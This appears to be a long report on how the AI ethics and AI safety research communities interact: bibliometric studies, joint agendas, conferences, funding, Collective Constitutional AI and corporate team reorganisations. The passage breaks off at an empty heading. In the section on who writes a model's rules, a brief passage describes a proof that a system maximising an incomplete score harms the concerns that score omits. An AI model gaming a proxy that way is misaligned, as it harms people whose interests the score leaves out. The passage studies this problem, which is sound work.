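The two communities study different subjects even when they work in the same building. About 11% of the safety abstracts mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts. Researchers who found that toxicity filters and similar safeguards harm speakers of African American English presented this as an ethics problem, even though the safeguards were safety measures.

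### Who discusses the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh avoided some of these difficulties by choosing papers based on their source. In the October 2026 version of their study, the ethics papers are the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES. The safety papers come from an earlier review and from the publications of 35 laboratories and other organisations, including preprints. The total is 3,555 papers.

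A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement with the other field's positions and on integration of the two fields' concerns, the two criteria that separate the four modes. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high. The results cover the 3,536 papers with full text available.

| Mode | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
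| Compartmentalized coexistence | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Overall, 95.4% of the papers were classed as disengaged, but the test was strict. A safety paper about fairness got the lowest engagement score unless it also discussed ethics as a field. Most research papers are about one narrow problem, and someone who audits hiring software has no particular reason to discuss loss of control. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also give no comparison with other pairs of neighbouring fields, so it is unclear whether 95.4% is unusual. A quarter of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers referred to the other field somewhere, usually in passing.

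Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational. One argument in the ethics papers is that fears about loss of control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. Safety papers were more likely to bridge the two fields, mainly because they mentioned the other field more often. Among papers that mentioned the other field, the bridging rates were similar (4.8% for ethics and 5.4% for safety), but 5.5% of ethics papers were confrontational, compared with 0.9% of safety papers.

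The counts of confrontational papers, 26 from ethics and 6 from safety, don't show that safety researchers are more polite. The numbers are small, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded blog posts, while safety researchers do much of their arguing on web forums.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores by rating all 172 papers that it had first placed in one of the three rare modes, plus 100 chosen at random from the disengaged ones. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is not very good. They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it and changed their scores if the reasons persuaded them, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62.

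The first pair of figures is the better guide to reliability, because the human raters had seen the model's arguments by the second round. The model may also have mislabelled some papers as disengaged. If even 2% of the papers it gave that label belong in the rare modes, those modes would contain about 67 more papers than the 163 it found. Disengagement would still be by far the most common mode, but the exact sizes of the other three are uncertain.

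### Where the fields meet, and five joint problems

The two fields overlap most directly on value alignment. About 31% of bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning and people's values, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. Researchers who bridge the fields might take a safety method, such as training a model on human preferences, and ask whose preferences it should learn. But value alignment was just as common in the confrontational papers, which question whether anyone can combine people's conflicting values into a single target.

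The two fields also overlap on evaluation: roughly three-quarters of the rare-mode papers from each discussed what tests of AI systems can prove. Governance is a third area of overlap. Researchers in both fields worry about weak international coordination, but ethics researchers mostly want to establish who is liable and accountable, while safety researchers are more concerned with keeping systems reliable throughout their use.

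The two fields almost never engage with each other over technical robustness, a system's ability to withstand attacks and unusual inputs. About 20% of disengaged papers dealt with it, but none of the 59 bridging or 32 confrontational papers did, perhaps because an engineer can make a model harder to attack without taking a position on the other field. A similar pattern may hold for fairness. Bridging and confrontational papers named discrimination as a risk more often than disengaged papers did, but they offered a method for reducing it less often. These differences were not statistically significant, and nobody independently checked the topic labels.

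From the 163 papers in the rare modes, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew five problems for the fields to work on together:

1. What evaluations can establish. On the ethics side, Eriksson and colleagues complain that many benchmarks do not clearly define what they measure. On the safety side, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes meant to detect whether a model treats a sentence as true might be detecting something else, such as whether the sentence contains a negation.
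2. How safeguards interfere with one another. Ghazi and colleagues proved that it is harder to make a learning system both robust and private than to achieve either goal alone.
3. How open AI models should be. Safety researchers fear misuse of open models, while ethics researchers ask who controls AI and who can afford it. Kapoor and colleagues, for instance, argue that open models protect people who depend on a company that might change its strategy.
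4. Whether many AI systems are safe together. Agents built from the same components could share a weakness and fail in the same way. Only six of the papers took up problems of this kind.
5. How to keep public oversight effective while developers race each other. One proposal is to set standards for audit reports independently of the firms under audit.

Thirteen of the 38 bridging papers from safety discussed public oversight, but only one of the 21 from ethics did, although ethics researchers have studied audits extensively. An ethics researcher who wanted to start a joint project could begin with public oversight, using existing audit methods.

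The two fields may also be converging. The titles and abstracts of safety papers have become more similar to those of ethics papers over the years. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that safety may be moving towards ethics, but warn that the similarity may only reflect AI writing tools making all scientific prose sound alike.

### What the papers cannot show

Neither pair of researchers measured funding, friendship, policy work or arguments on social media. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that money and lobbying may be the main causes of confrontation. Roytburg and Miller note that people can influence each other without writing a paper together.

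Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers, 77 of whom identified with more than one research area. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than those in sociotechnical research or governance. One doctoral student, whose adviser mainly wanted better benchmark scores, planned to "shoehorn in" the topics the student cared about while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Because Bo and colleagues recruited mostly through a conference for both fields, their respondents were probably more open to the other field than most researchers.

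Policy work matters most for judging alliances, but almost none of it shows up in research papers. For example, the safety researcher Stuart Russell and the robot ethicist Alan Winfield both signed the pause letter, but this added no link to a co-authorship network and did not change any paper's score.

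## What have shared research agendas, conferences and funding produced?

Since 2018, researchers have written several proposals for work that AI ethics and AI safety could share. The early ones treated the division as one between people who worried about today's AI and people who worried about AI decades away. Later ones called for "sociotechnical" safety research, which studies a model together with the people, institutions and setting around it. The proposals have led to some joint experiments and a new annual conference, but apparently not to any dedicated funding.

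### From near-term and long-term to sociotechnical

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides presentists and futurists. He wanted them to unite as "societalists", who develop AI for its effects on society, against "intellectualists", who pursue it for its own sake. The two sides could share a professional norm of caring about social effects, technical research that makes any AI system more beneficial, and policies that build lasting expertise in government. He advised starting with present problems, because AI researchers are easier to persuade about them, and hoped the norms would survive until more advanced systems arrived.

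A weakness of Baum's new dividing line was that it would put some AI executives on the same side as their strongest critics. Executives such as Sam Altman, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, say they care about AI's effects on society, so they would count as societalists too.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh gave each side a reason to read the other's work in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They argued that people worried about the distant future should care about present policies and collaborations, because these could shape what happens later, and that those worried about the present could use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning.

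In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued that sorting people into "near-term" and "long-term" camps was a mistake because the labels mix up four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects come, how certain they are and how extreme they are. Biased hiring software, for example, is current technology, but the inequality it deepens could last for generations. Researchers who think in two camps easily overlook such cases.

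The labels also produced arguments that did not address the opposing view. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument had never depended on its coming soon.

Other researchers developed these ideas. Baum (2020), in *Medium-term artificial intelligence and society*, suggested that the two groups could find common ground in the period between the near and long term. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed that they cooperate on selected policies without having to agree on the reasons. Meanwhile, AI progressed so quickly that many safety researchers began to focus on the next five to ten years. The two groups are now less divided over timing than they were in 2018, but they still disagree about power.

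Baum cited the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example of technical research that everyone could support. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) tested three of the earlier paper's categories against real failures. Raji and Dobbe wrote it at the AI Now Institute, probably around 2020, the date of the latest work they cite.

One category is safe exploration, or avoiding harm while a system is still learning. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Federal investigators faulted the company's "inadequate safety culture", a problem that a better learning algorithm would not have fixed. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did.

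For scalable oversight, their example was a Texas cancer centre that spent $62 million over five years on an IBM Watson system that recommended treatments. Privacy law prevented the system from using patient records, so it used medical guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a new drug on evidence from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines in response, but Watson's recommendations stayed the same. The project ended without any doctor trusting the tool enough to use it on patients.

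Raji and Dobbe's strongest criticism is that the 2016 paper treats negative side effects as accidents that designers did not intend, when companies sometimes know about a harm and accept it. Netflix released viewers' records for a contest to improve its recommendations, and only a lawsuit under an unusually strict privacy law stopped the practice. The paper's categories also leave out harm done in building a system, such as low pay for the people who label its data.

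Lazar and Nelson (2023) made this argument in *Science*, in a piece titled *AI safety on whose terms?* They wrote that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit both current and future dangers. Seth Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. At the time, Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models, and AI companies were announcing safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products.

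Their editorial became a standard reference. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* puts it first in a reading list. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applied the older criticism to the International AI Safety Report, a review of AI risks meant to inform governments.

### Who should write a model's rules?

One question that needs both fields is who should write the rules that a chatbot learns to follow. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, and a language model uses them to rank possible answers. The developers use these rankings to train a second model to score answers, then use the scores to adjust the chatbot. Anthropic's own researchers wrote the earlier lists of principles.

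In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI model should follow. Participants voted on rules and proposed their own, and the organisers kept those with enough support. According to Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, the public's list differed significantly from the developers'. The researchers trained a model on each list. The two models performed equally well, and the one trained on the public's rules was slightly less biased on a standard test.

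Researchers at Google DeepMind tried a different method, called STELA. They held focus groups with women, African Americans, Southeast Asian Americans and Latinos, and turned the discussions into rules. They planned to have experts in fields such as human rights review the rules. These rules also differed from the developers' rules.

Training such models and measuring what changes requires engineers. But keeping only rules with broad support may favour the majority, and engineering tests cannot settle whether that is fair or whether a company should be running a democratic process at all. The STELA study held discussions with participants, but its researchers wrote the rules.

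Safety researchers also have a mathematical reason to care about who is consulted. Suppose a designer values several independent things, but the system's score counts only some of them. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that, under mild assumptions, a system that keeps raising this score will eventually make the outcome arbitrarily bad for the designer by reducing the things the score leaves out.

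Hadfield-Menell pointed out that the proof also works if each of the things matters to a different person. Anyone whose concern is missing from the score then ends up worse off than before. For example, a video app that maximises adults' viewing time and advertisers' sales but ignores children's sleep will keep the household up late if that raises the score.

The proof assumes that the things are independent. If parents of tired children cancelled their subscriptions, the app's maker would have a reason to protect sleep. How well the result applies to real systems is still an open question.

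### Social science without the ethics?

Some ethics advocates fear that safety researchers will adopt social science methods but leave out concerns about justice and power. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen even with good intentions. The agenda grew mostly out of discussions at a workshop of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Several of its 15 proposals would suit ethics researchers, including clearer liability law, support for whistleblowers, and feedback on fairness from a wide range of people before a powerful system is released. Another proposal, to study AI accidents in their social context, resembles earlier work by Raji and Dobbe.

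Curtis and colleagues excluded ideas that did not involve new research, such as creating public institutions or changing how companies are structured. That rule is reasonable for a research agenda, but it excludes much of what ethics advocates most want. None of the 14 authors listed AI Now, the Distributed AI Research Institute or Data & Society as an affiliation.

"Uplift" studies are randomised trials that measure how much AI improves people's ability to do something. They involve people as well as a model, yet a team could complete one without asking who is harmed or who profits. Bo and colleagues criticise such trials for measuring average effects in controlled conditions and giving little insight into how people experience harm. They use the term "human-washing" for studies that include human participants only to look rigorous.

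Brian Chen, the policy director of Data & Society, made a broader objection in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023). He compared AI safety with the "right to safety" that the Truman administration promoted in response to white mob violence against Black Americans. Drawing on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, he argued that this language turned a demand for racial equality into a programme to modernise the police, which helped prisons to grow. He feared that "safe AI" would similarly leave activists with audits and reporting rules, but no way to challenge mass data collection or workers' loss of power. Data & Society also published the reading list in favour of sociotechnical safety, so both views exist within the same organisation.

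Some safety advocates dislike the broader definition for the opposite reason. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted different names for preventing extinction and for making banks' AI lend fairly. He suspected that bias researchers who scorned extinction risk were broadening the term to stop work on preventing extinction. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said more mildly that people should name the particular problem they mean. Nelson replied that safety work had always been broad and that the British government had tried to narrow it.

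Yudkowsky is right that these are different problems, and precise names would help. But developers use the same rules and training to shape how a chatbot treats dangerous requests and how it treats minority users, so people working on one problem cannot ignore the other.

### Meetings for both groups

Lazar helped organise a workshop at Stanford on 16 and 17 November 2023 that brought together researchers on AI safety and researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. His laboratory at the Australian National University hosted it with two Stanford centres. The speakers came from universities, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, and most of them studied the social aspects of AI. Valenzuela and Harding do not name any speakers from Redwood Research, METR or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

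In the opening talk, Shazeda Ahmed of UCLA described AI safety as a close community held together by its web forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions. She thought ethics researchers could learn from how well it organised itself. Marie-Therese Png of Oxford argued that safety work also had to address the cheap labour that AI companies get from poorer countries. Participants complained that much AI safety work leaves out community advocacy groups. Many also felt that adjusting a finished model with human feedback, as most companies do, comes too late.

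The workshop produced a public report but no joint demand. Lazar and others were planning further events, according to *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, from Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has worked on a larger scale. It held its first conference on 6 and 7 February 2025 at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Attendance was free but by invitation only, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*.

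The speakers included the safety advocates Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the economist Joseph Stiglitz, the journalist Maria Ressa, and Kate Crawford, who co-founded AI Now. ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation, recommended Crawford's talk alongside those of the three safety advocates. In 2016 Crawford had called fears of superintelligence a "distraction" from discrimination, and Baum had quoted her as a typical presentist.

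The conference ended with a ten-point call to action, just before a government summit in the same city. An attendee from a Washington advocacy group was not sure that the conference had reached anyone new, writing in the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) that it had "primarily convened those already committed to AI safety".

The second conference, at UNESCO's Paris headquarters in early 2026, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety* (2026). The members of one panel, on AI, human values and social norms, came mostly from the ethics side. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* lists Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy and a speaker from the human rights group WITNESS. The association published over 660 pages of proceedings in July,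 including Roytburg and Miller's study of how rarely the two fields write papers together.

Some participants were disappointed. One governance researcher told Bo and colleagues that "the safety groups have money and presence" at IASEAI. A sociotechnical researcher thought the attempts to bridge the two camps had been superficial and "didn't quite work this year". These are only two people's opinions, but they fit the attendee's comment about the first conference.

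The ethics conferences FAccT and AIES have contributed mostly through individual papers. Prunkl and Whittlestone presented one at AIES in 2020, and Dobbe presented work on system safety at FAccT in 2022. Neither is known for joint sessions between the two communities.

### What gets in the way

In August 2026 Bo and colleagues published the best evidence so far on what researchers find difficult. They asked specifically about research with human participants, such as interviews and experiments. This kind of research is more common in ethics than in safety. Of their 93 survey respondents, 32 were technical researchers, 26 were sociotechnical researchers, 25 worked in governance and 10 did normative work such as philosophy. They also interviewed 17 people, 14 at universities and only one in industry.

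All the groups wanted to do more research with people than they were doing. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), they rated lack of time as the biggest barrier, at 2.6, followed by funding (2.3), access to participants (1.8) and lack of collaborators (1.7). Worries about careers and publication scored about 1.

The interviews show why money matters. One researcher had designed a roughly $300,000 neuroscience study of how people work with AI but could not run it after losing a major grant. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000.

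Attitudes were also a barrier. One technical researcher thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. Another, who works on theory, avoided human studies because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as "'woman' research".

Bo and colleagues conclude that the two fields lack access to each other's people and knowledge but do not disagree about what matters. This may be true of their interviewees, who probably liked human research already. But Timnit Gebru and others who reject the safety movement's philosophy do disagree about what matters, and meeting more safety researchers would be unlikely to change their minds.

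### Who pays for joint work?

Humanity AI, a $500 million initiative by ten foundations, is the largest new source of money on the ethics side. It averages $100 million a year across five areas, which the blogger bradleclerc lists in *Closing the Gap* as democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security.

Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2025 were about three and a half times the yearly average of Humanity AI's five-year pledge. Bradleclerc calls the pledge about four times Coefficient Giving's annual spending on AI safety, but that compares the five-year total with a single year of spending and uses an old figure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has given about another $152 million since 2019.

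Bradleclerc also argues that almost nobody funds work that combines AI ethics and AI safety. For example, a researcher might want to examine a language model's inner workings to find out how it encodes racial bias, which would apply a safety method to an ethics concern. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for proposals listed 21 research directions, none of them framed around racial bias, and Humanity AI's five areas do not mention technical methods. The researcher would have to play down half of the project when applying to either funder.

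This is plausible, but bradleclerc bases it on how the funders describe their programmes and gives no example of a rejected application. Funders may be more flexible in practice. Bo and colleagues interviewed a grant reviewer who had seen promising moves towards including sociotechnical research.

It is unclear whether any major funder requires grantees to collaborate across the two fields. The grants needed would be small by the standards of AI safety funding. The abandoned neuroscience study would have cost less than a thousandth of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025.

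## What happened to ethics and safety teams inside AI companies?

AI companies are in some ways the easiest place for the two groups to work together. Their ethics and safety staff study the same models and try to influence the same decision, whether to release them. If they find that a chatbot stereotypes older people, they can ask their engineering colleagues to retrain it, rather than publish a paper about it as an outsider might. The two groups also share methods. According to Fortune (2024), techniques that keep models from using racist language or explaining how to make bioweapons came from researchers working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most tasks.

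This closeness also makes joint work fragile. The same executives set both teams' budgets, approve what they publish and can dissolve them. If an ordinary coalition ends, its members can go back to their own organisations, but a company team has no separate organisation to go back to.

### Google DeepMind's taxonomy and three layers

In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues, in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, set out the harms that such models might do. Their work became the basis for much of DeepMind's later research on the subject. They sorted the harms into six areas:

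- discrimination, hate speech and exclusion
- leaks of private or dangerous information
- misinformation
- malicious use
- harm from the way people relate to chatbots, such as trusting them too much
- environmental and economic harm

The list includes harms that researchers had already observed and harms they only anticipated, so it avoids the split between near-term and long-term risks. People from both groups wrote it, including Abeba Birhane from the ethics side, and Geoffrey Irving and Zachary Kenton, who worked on alignment. However, loss of human control was not one of the six areas.

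DeepMind drew on this research in 2022 when it trained Sparrow, an experimental chatbot. Its researchers wrote 23 rules, such as not using stereotypes, paid people to try to make the chatbot break them, and trained it on the results. Testers could still make Sparrow break a rule about 8% of the time. It also kept some biases that showed up only across many answers, because each answer could follow the rules while the overall pattern favoured one group.

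In 2023 Weidinger and colleagues, in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, proposed testing in three layers. Take misinformation as an example:

1. Capability. Testers check how often the model gives false answers.
2. Human interaction. They watch people use it, to learn whether users believe the false answers and whether it works worse for some groups than for others.
3. Systemic impact. They look for effects on a whole society, such as falling trust in public media.

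*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) explains that a bad result in the first layer is an early warning but does not prove that anyone will be harmed. The third layer is hard for a company to test before release, because some of the effects appear only once millions of people use the product.

Other researchers have taken up both frameworks. For instance, *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, started from the 2021 taxonomy. In April 2024, Google moved its Responsible AI teams from Google Research to DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building the models. DeepMind's evaluators reported that year that similar methods worked for established and emerging harms. But in May, DeepMind adopted a separate Frontier Safety Framework, which set thresholds only for severe dangers.

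### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic's societal impacts team began with one person, Deep Ganguli, who had been research director of a Stanford AI institute. By December 2025 it had nine members in a company of more than 2,000, according to *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (Field, 2025). They study subjects such as discrimination, elections and people's emotional reliance on chatbots.

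Some of the societal impacts team's work directly helps safety staff. The team's tool Clio groups conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, by topic. It uncovered a network of bots producing spam that the company's safety filters had missed, and Anthropic then made Clio part of its safety monitoring. The team also built and ran tests of how people might misuse Claude in elections, and the safety team used the results to set its priorities.

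The team's best-known attempt to change the model itself was the 2023 project with the Collective Intelligence Project, in which members of the public helped write a chatbot's rules. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how it worked:

1. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had never heard of generative AI, and could not balance the sample by race because the recruiting firm did not track it.
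2. Participants voted on 21 starting statements and, after voting 30 times, could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unusable entries, which left 275 statements.
3. Software sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions, one nearly twice as large as the other. It scored each statement by multiplying the share who agreed in one group by the share who agreed in the other.
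4. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score that got in was 0.723.
5. They reworded the statements as instructions beginning "Choose the response that", then trained one model on the public's list and another on Anthropic's. Everything else about the training was the same.

The scoring rule favours statements that both groups like. Suppose 90% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agreed with one of the starting statements, that AI should put the needs of marginalised communities first. About 76% of all voters would have agreed, but the score would be only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, far too low for the statement to be included.

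The two lists shared about half their ideas. The public's list put more weight on impartiality and included a request for responses that were "adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". Both models got about 72% on a general-knowledge test and 85% on school mathematics. The researchers also tested the models for bias with a standard set of ambiguous questions. A question might describe an old man and a young man trying to book a taxi by phone, then ask which of them struggled. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a biased model picks the old man. The publicly trained model was less biased in all nine categories, with the largest improvement on disability.

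Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society called the gains "modest". Huang and colleagues trained only one model on each list, and human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. The models' harm scores differed slightly, but Huang and colleagues call this measure "harmlessness" in the text and "harmfulness" in a table, so it is hard to tell which model did better. They also did not measure whether either model followed its own rules. *C3AI* (2025), a follow-up study, reports that nobody else had studied how closely such models follow a particular rule either.

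*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises the objection that this process amounts to majority rule. The scoring method partly answers this, because a large group cannot outvote a small one. But it protects only groups that vote differently from others. Deaf people would get no special protection if they were spread across both groups, and a demand made on behalf of a minority could fail because one group disliked it.

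Anthropic adopted at least one idea from the project, a principle on respect for disability rights, which it added when it released its Claude 3 models in March 2024. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, which it calls "the final authority" on how it wants Claude to behave. The constitution has more than 35,000 tokens, or word fragments (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*), and is far longer than the old list of principles. Anthropic's staff wrote it with comments from outside reviewers, and the public did not vote on it.

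Anthropic's societal impacts team became part of the new Anthropic Institute on 11 March 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The institute also includes the Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and a group of economists. It began with about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. This puts researchers on social harm and researchers on extreme risks under one leader, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. But Anthropic describes the institute's main goal as telling the world what the company is learning, while most members of the societal impacts team had told Field that they wanted more influence on Anthropic's products.

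### Thirteen reorganisations

The table shows major changes to AI companies' ethics and safety teams since 2020. "Merged" means a team moved under different management or joined a larger unit, "split" means its members went to different teams, and "dismantled" means most of its remaining members lost their jobs.

| Date | Team | Main concern | Change | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2020 to Feb 2021 | Google, Ethical AI | Ethics | Merged | Google forced out both leaders and put the team under a new head of responsible AI |
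| Sep 2022 | Meta, Responsible Innovation | Ethics | Split | Most of about two dozen people were to continue similar work elsewhere at Meta |
| Nov 2022 | Twitter, machine-learning ethics | Ethics | Dismantled | Twitter laid off all but one member |
| Oct 2022 to Mar 2023 | Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Ethics | Split, then dismantled | The team had about 30 people in 2020 and seven after October 2022; Microsoft laid off the rest in March |
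| Nov 2023 | Meta, Responsible AI | Ethics | Split | Most members joined the generative AI group |
| Jan 2024 | Google, Responsible Innovation | Ethics | Split | Google moved its internal reviewers of AI projects to other teams |
| Apr 2024 | Google, Responsible AI | Ethics | Merged | The teams moved from Google Research to DeepMind |
| May 2024 | OpenAI, Superalignment | Safety | Split | Both leaders left; other members joined other research teams |
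| Oct 2024 | OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Safety | Split | The leader resigned; other teams absorbed the work |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Both | Split | All seven members moved to other teams |
| Mar 2026 | Anthropic, Societal Impacts | Ethics | Merged | The team joined the Anthropic Institute |
| Jul 2026 | OpenAI, safety teams | Safety | Merged | The teams began reporting to a vice president of research and safety |
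| Jul 2026 | OpenAI, Preparedness | Safety | Split (disputed) | Specialists in other teams took over its areas of risk |

OpenAI disputes the last entry. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relied on a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the team. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this and said that research leaders for each area reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, separate leaders now handle separate dangers, and the dispute is mainly over whether they still form a team.

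Both dismantled teams worked on ethics and were closed during the technology industry's mass layoffs of 2022 and 2023. Safety teams also lost many people, but mostly through resignations and transfers.

### Why the companies did it

Cost cutting best explains what happened at Twitter, where Elon Musk had just bought the company and laid off about half its staff. It explains less at Microsoft, which was cutting 10,000 jobs and can't have saved much by including a team of seven. OpenAI called its 2026 changes streamlining, and Sam Altman had told staff to drop "side quests" before the company sold shares to the public. But according to The Next Web, nobody on its Preparedness team seems to have lost a job.

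The evidence that companies were in a hurry is stronger. In October 2022, Microsoft executive John Montgomery told the ethics team that the company's leaders wanted OpenAI's newest models in customers' hands very quickly. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and complained that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to work on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. The team got about 1% to 2%, partly on the oldest hardware, according to a New Yorker investigation that Tech Brew summarised.

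David Robinson made a similar complaint when he resigned from OpenAI in October 2026. He had led the drafting of its current rules on dangerous capabilities and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and should learn from the layers of backup in nuclear power plants, Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) reports. He blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and monitoring its models better.

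Conflict with management played a part in several cases. In 2020, Google asked Timnit Gebru to withdraw the Stochastic Parrots paper or take her name off it, and she set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while she said it had fired her. In February 2021, Google fired her co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, for moving confidential documents out of the company. OpenAI gave a similar reason in October 2026 for firing three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. They published a letter warning that their dismissal would make safety workers afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI responded the next day that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

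Both groups have also clashed with companies over publishing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune of a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish about AGI risks. Miles Brundage also wanted more freedom to publish than he had as leader of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) covered his departure.

The companies usually say they are moving the work closer to their products. Meta gave this reason in 2023. Microsoft said it had added responsible AI staff to its product teams and its Office of Responsible AI. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was integrating Superalignment's work more deeply into its research.

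This argument is reasonable, since a central team's warnings are easy to ignore and specialists who sit with the engineers may catch problems sooner. But those specialists then answer to managers who want to ship the product, and nobody may be responsible for overseeing risks across the company. Designers can also lose help applying general principles to their products. At Microsoft, the Ethics and Society team had provided that help, while the Office of Responsible AI wrote the principles.

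OpenAI made the same argument about its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, who left in July 2026 after less than a year. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* that she had been the company's only dedicated ethicist and that it did not replace her. A spokesperson said that ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team". Bakalar had made a similar point at a conference, where she warned against having one person serve as a company's moral centre, but at the time OpenAI still employed her to lead its ethics work.

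Companies seem to have cut their ethics and safety teams for overlapping reasons. Pressure to release products quickly hurt both. Ethics teams were more vulnerable to layoffs, while safety teams' disputes were more often about computing power and how much risk to accept.

### Did they defend each other?

Nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 outsiders signed a letter protesting Gebru's departure, but there is little sign of organised support from AI safety advocates. Meredith Whittaker later complained that Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google, had not stood up for Gebru and Mitchell when they took risks. Hinton replied that their concerns were less serious than the danger of AI taking over.

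The 2024 letter demanding a right to warn came closest to a joint defence. In October 2026 Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher who had led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, publicly questioned the firing of the three safety researchers. 爱范儿 quotes him as accepting that staff cannot freely disclose technical secrets, but asking what kind of information could justify such a drastic step.

Some individuals have combined ethics and safety work more successfully than the teams have. Before joining OpenAI, Robinson co-founded Upturn, a technology and civil rights group, and wrote a book about the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys. Mia Glaese, who co-wrote DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy, took charge of OpenAI's merged research and safety teams in July 2026. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI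 had placed safety under a research leader.

### Whose questions can stop a release?

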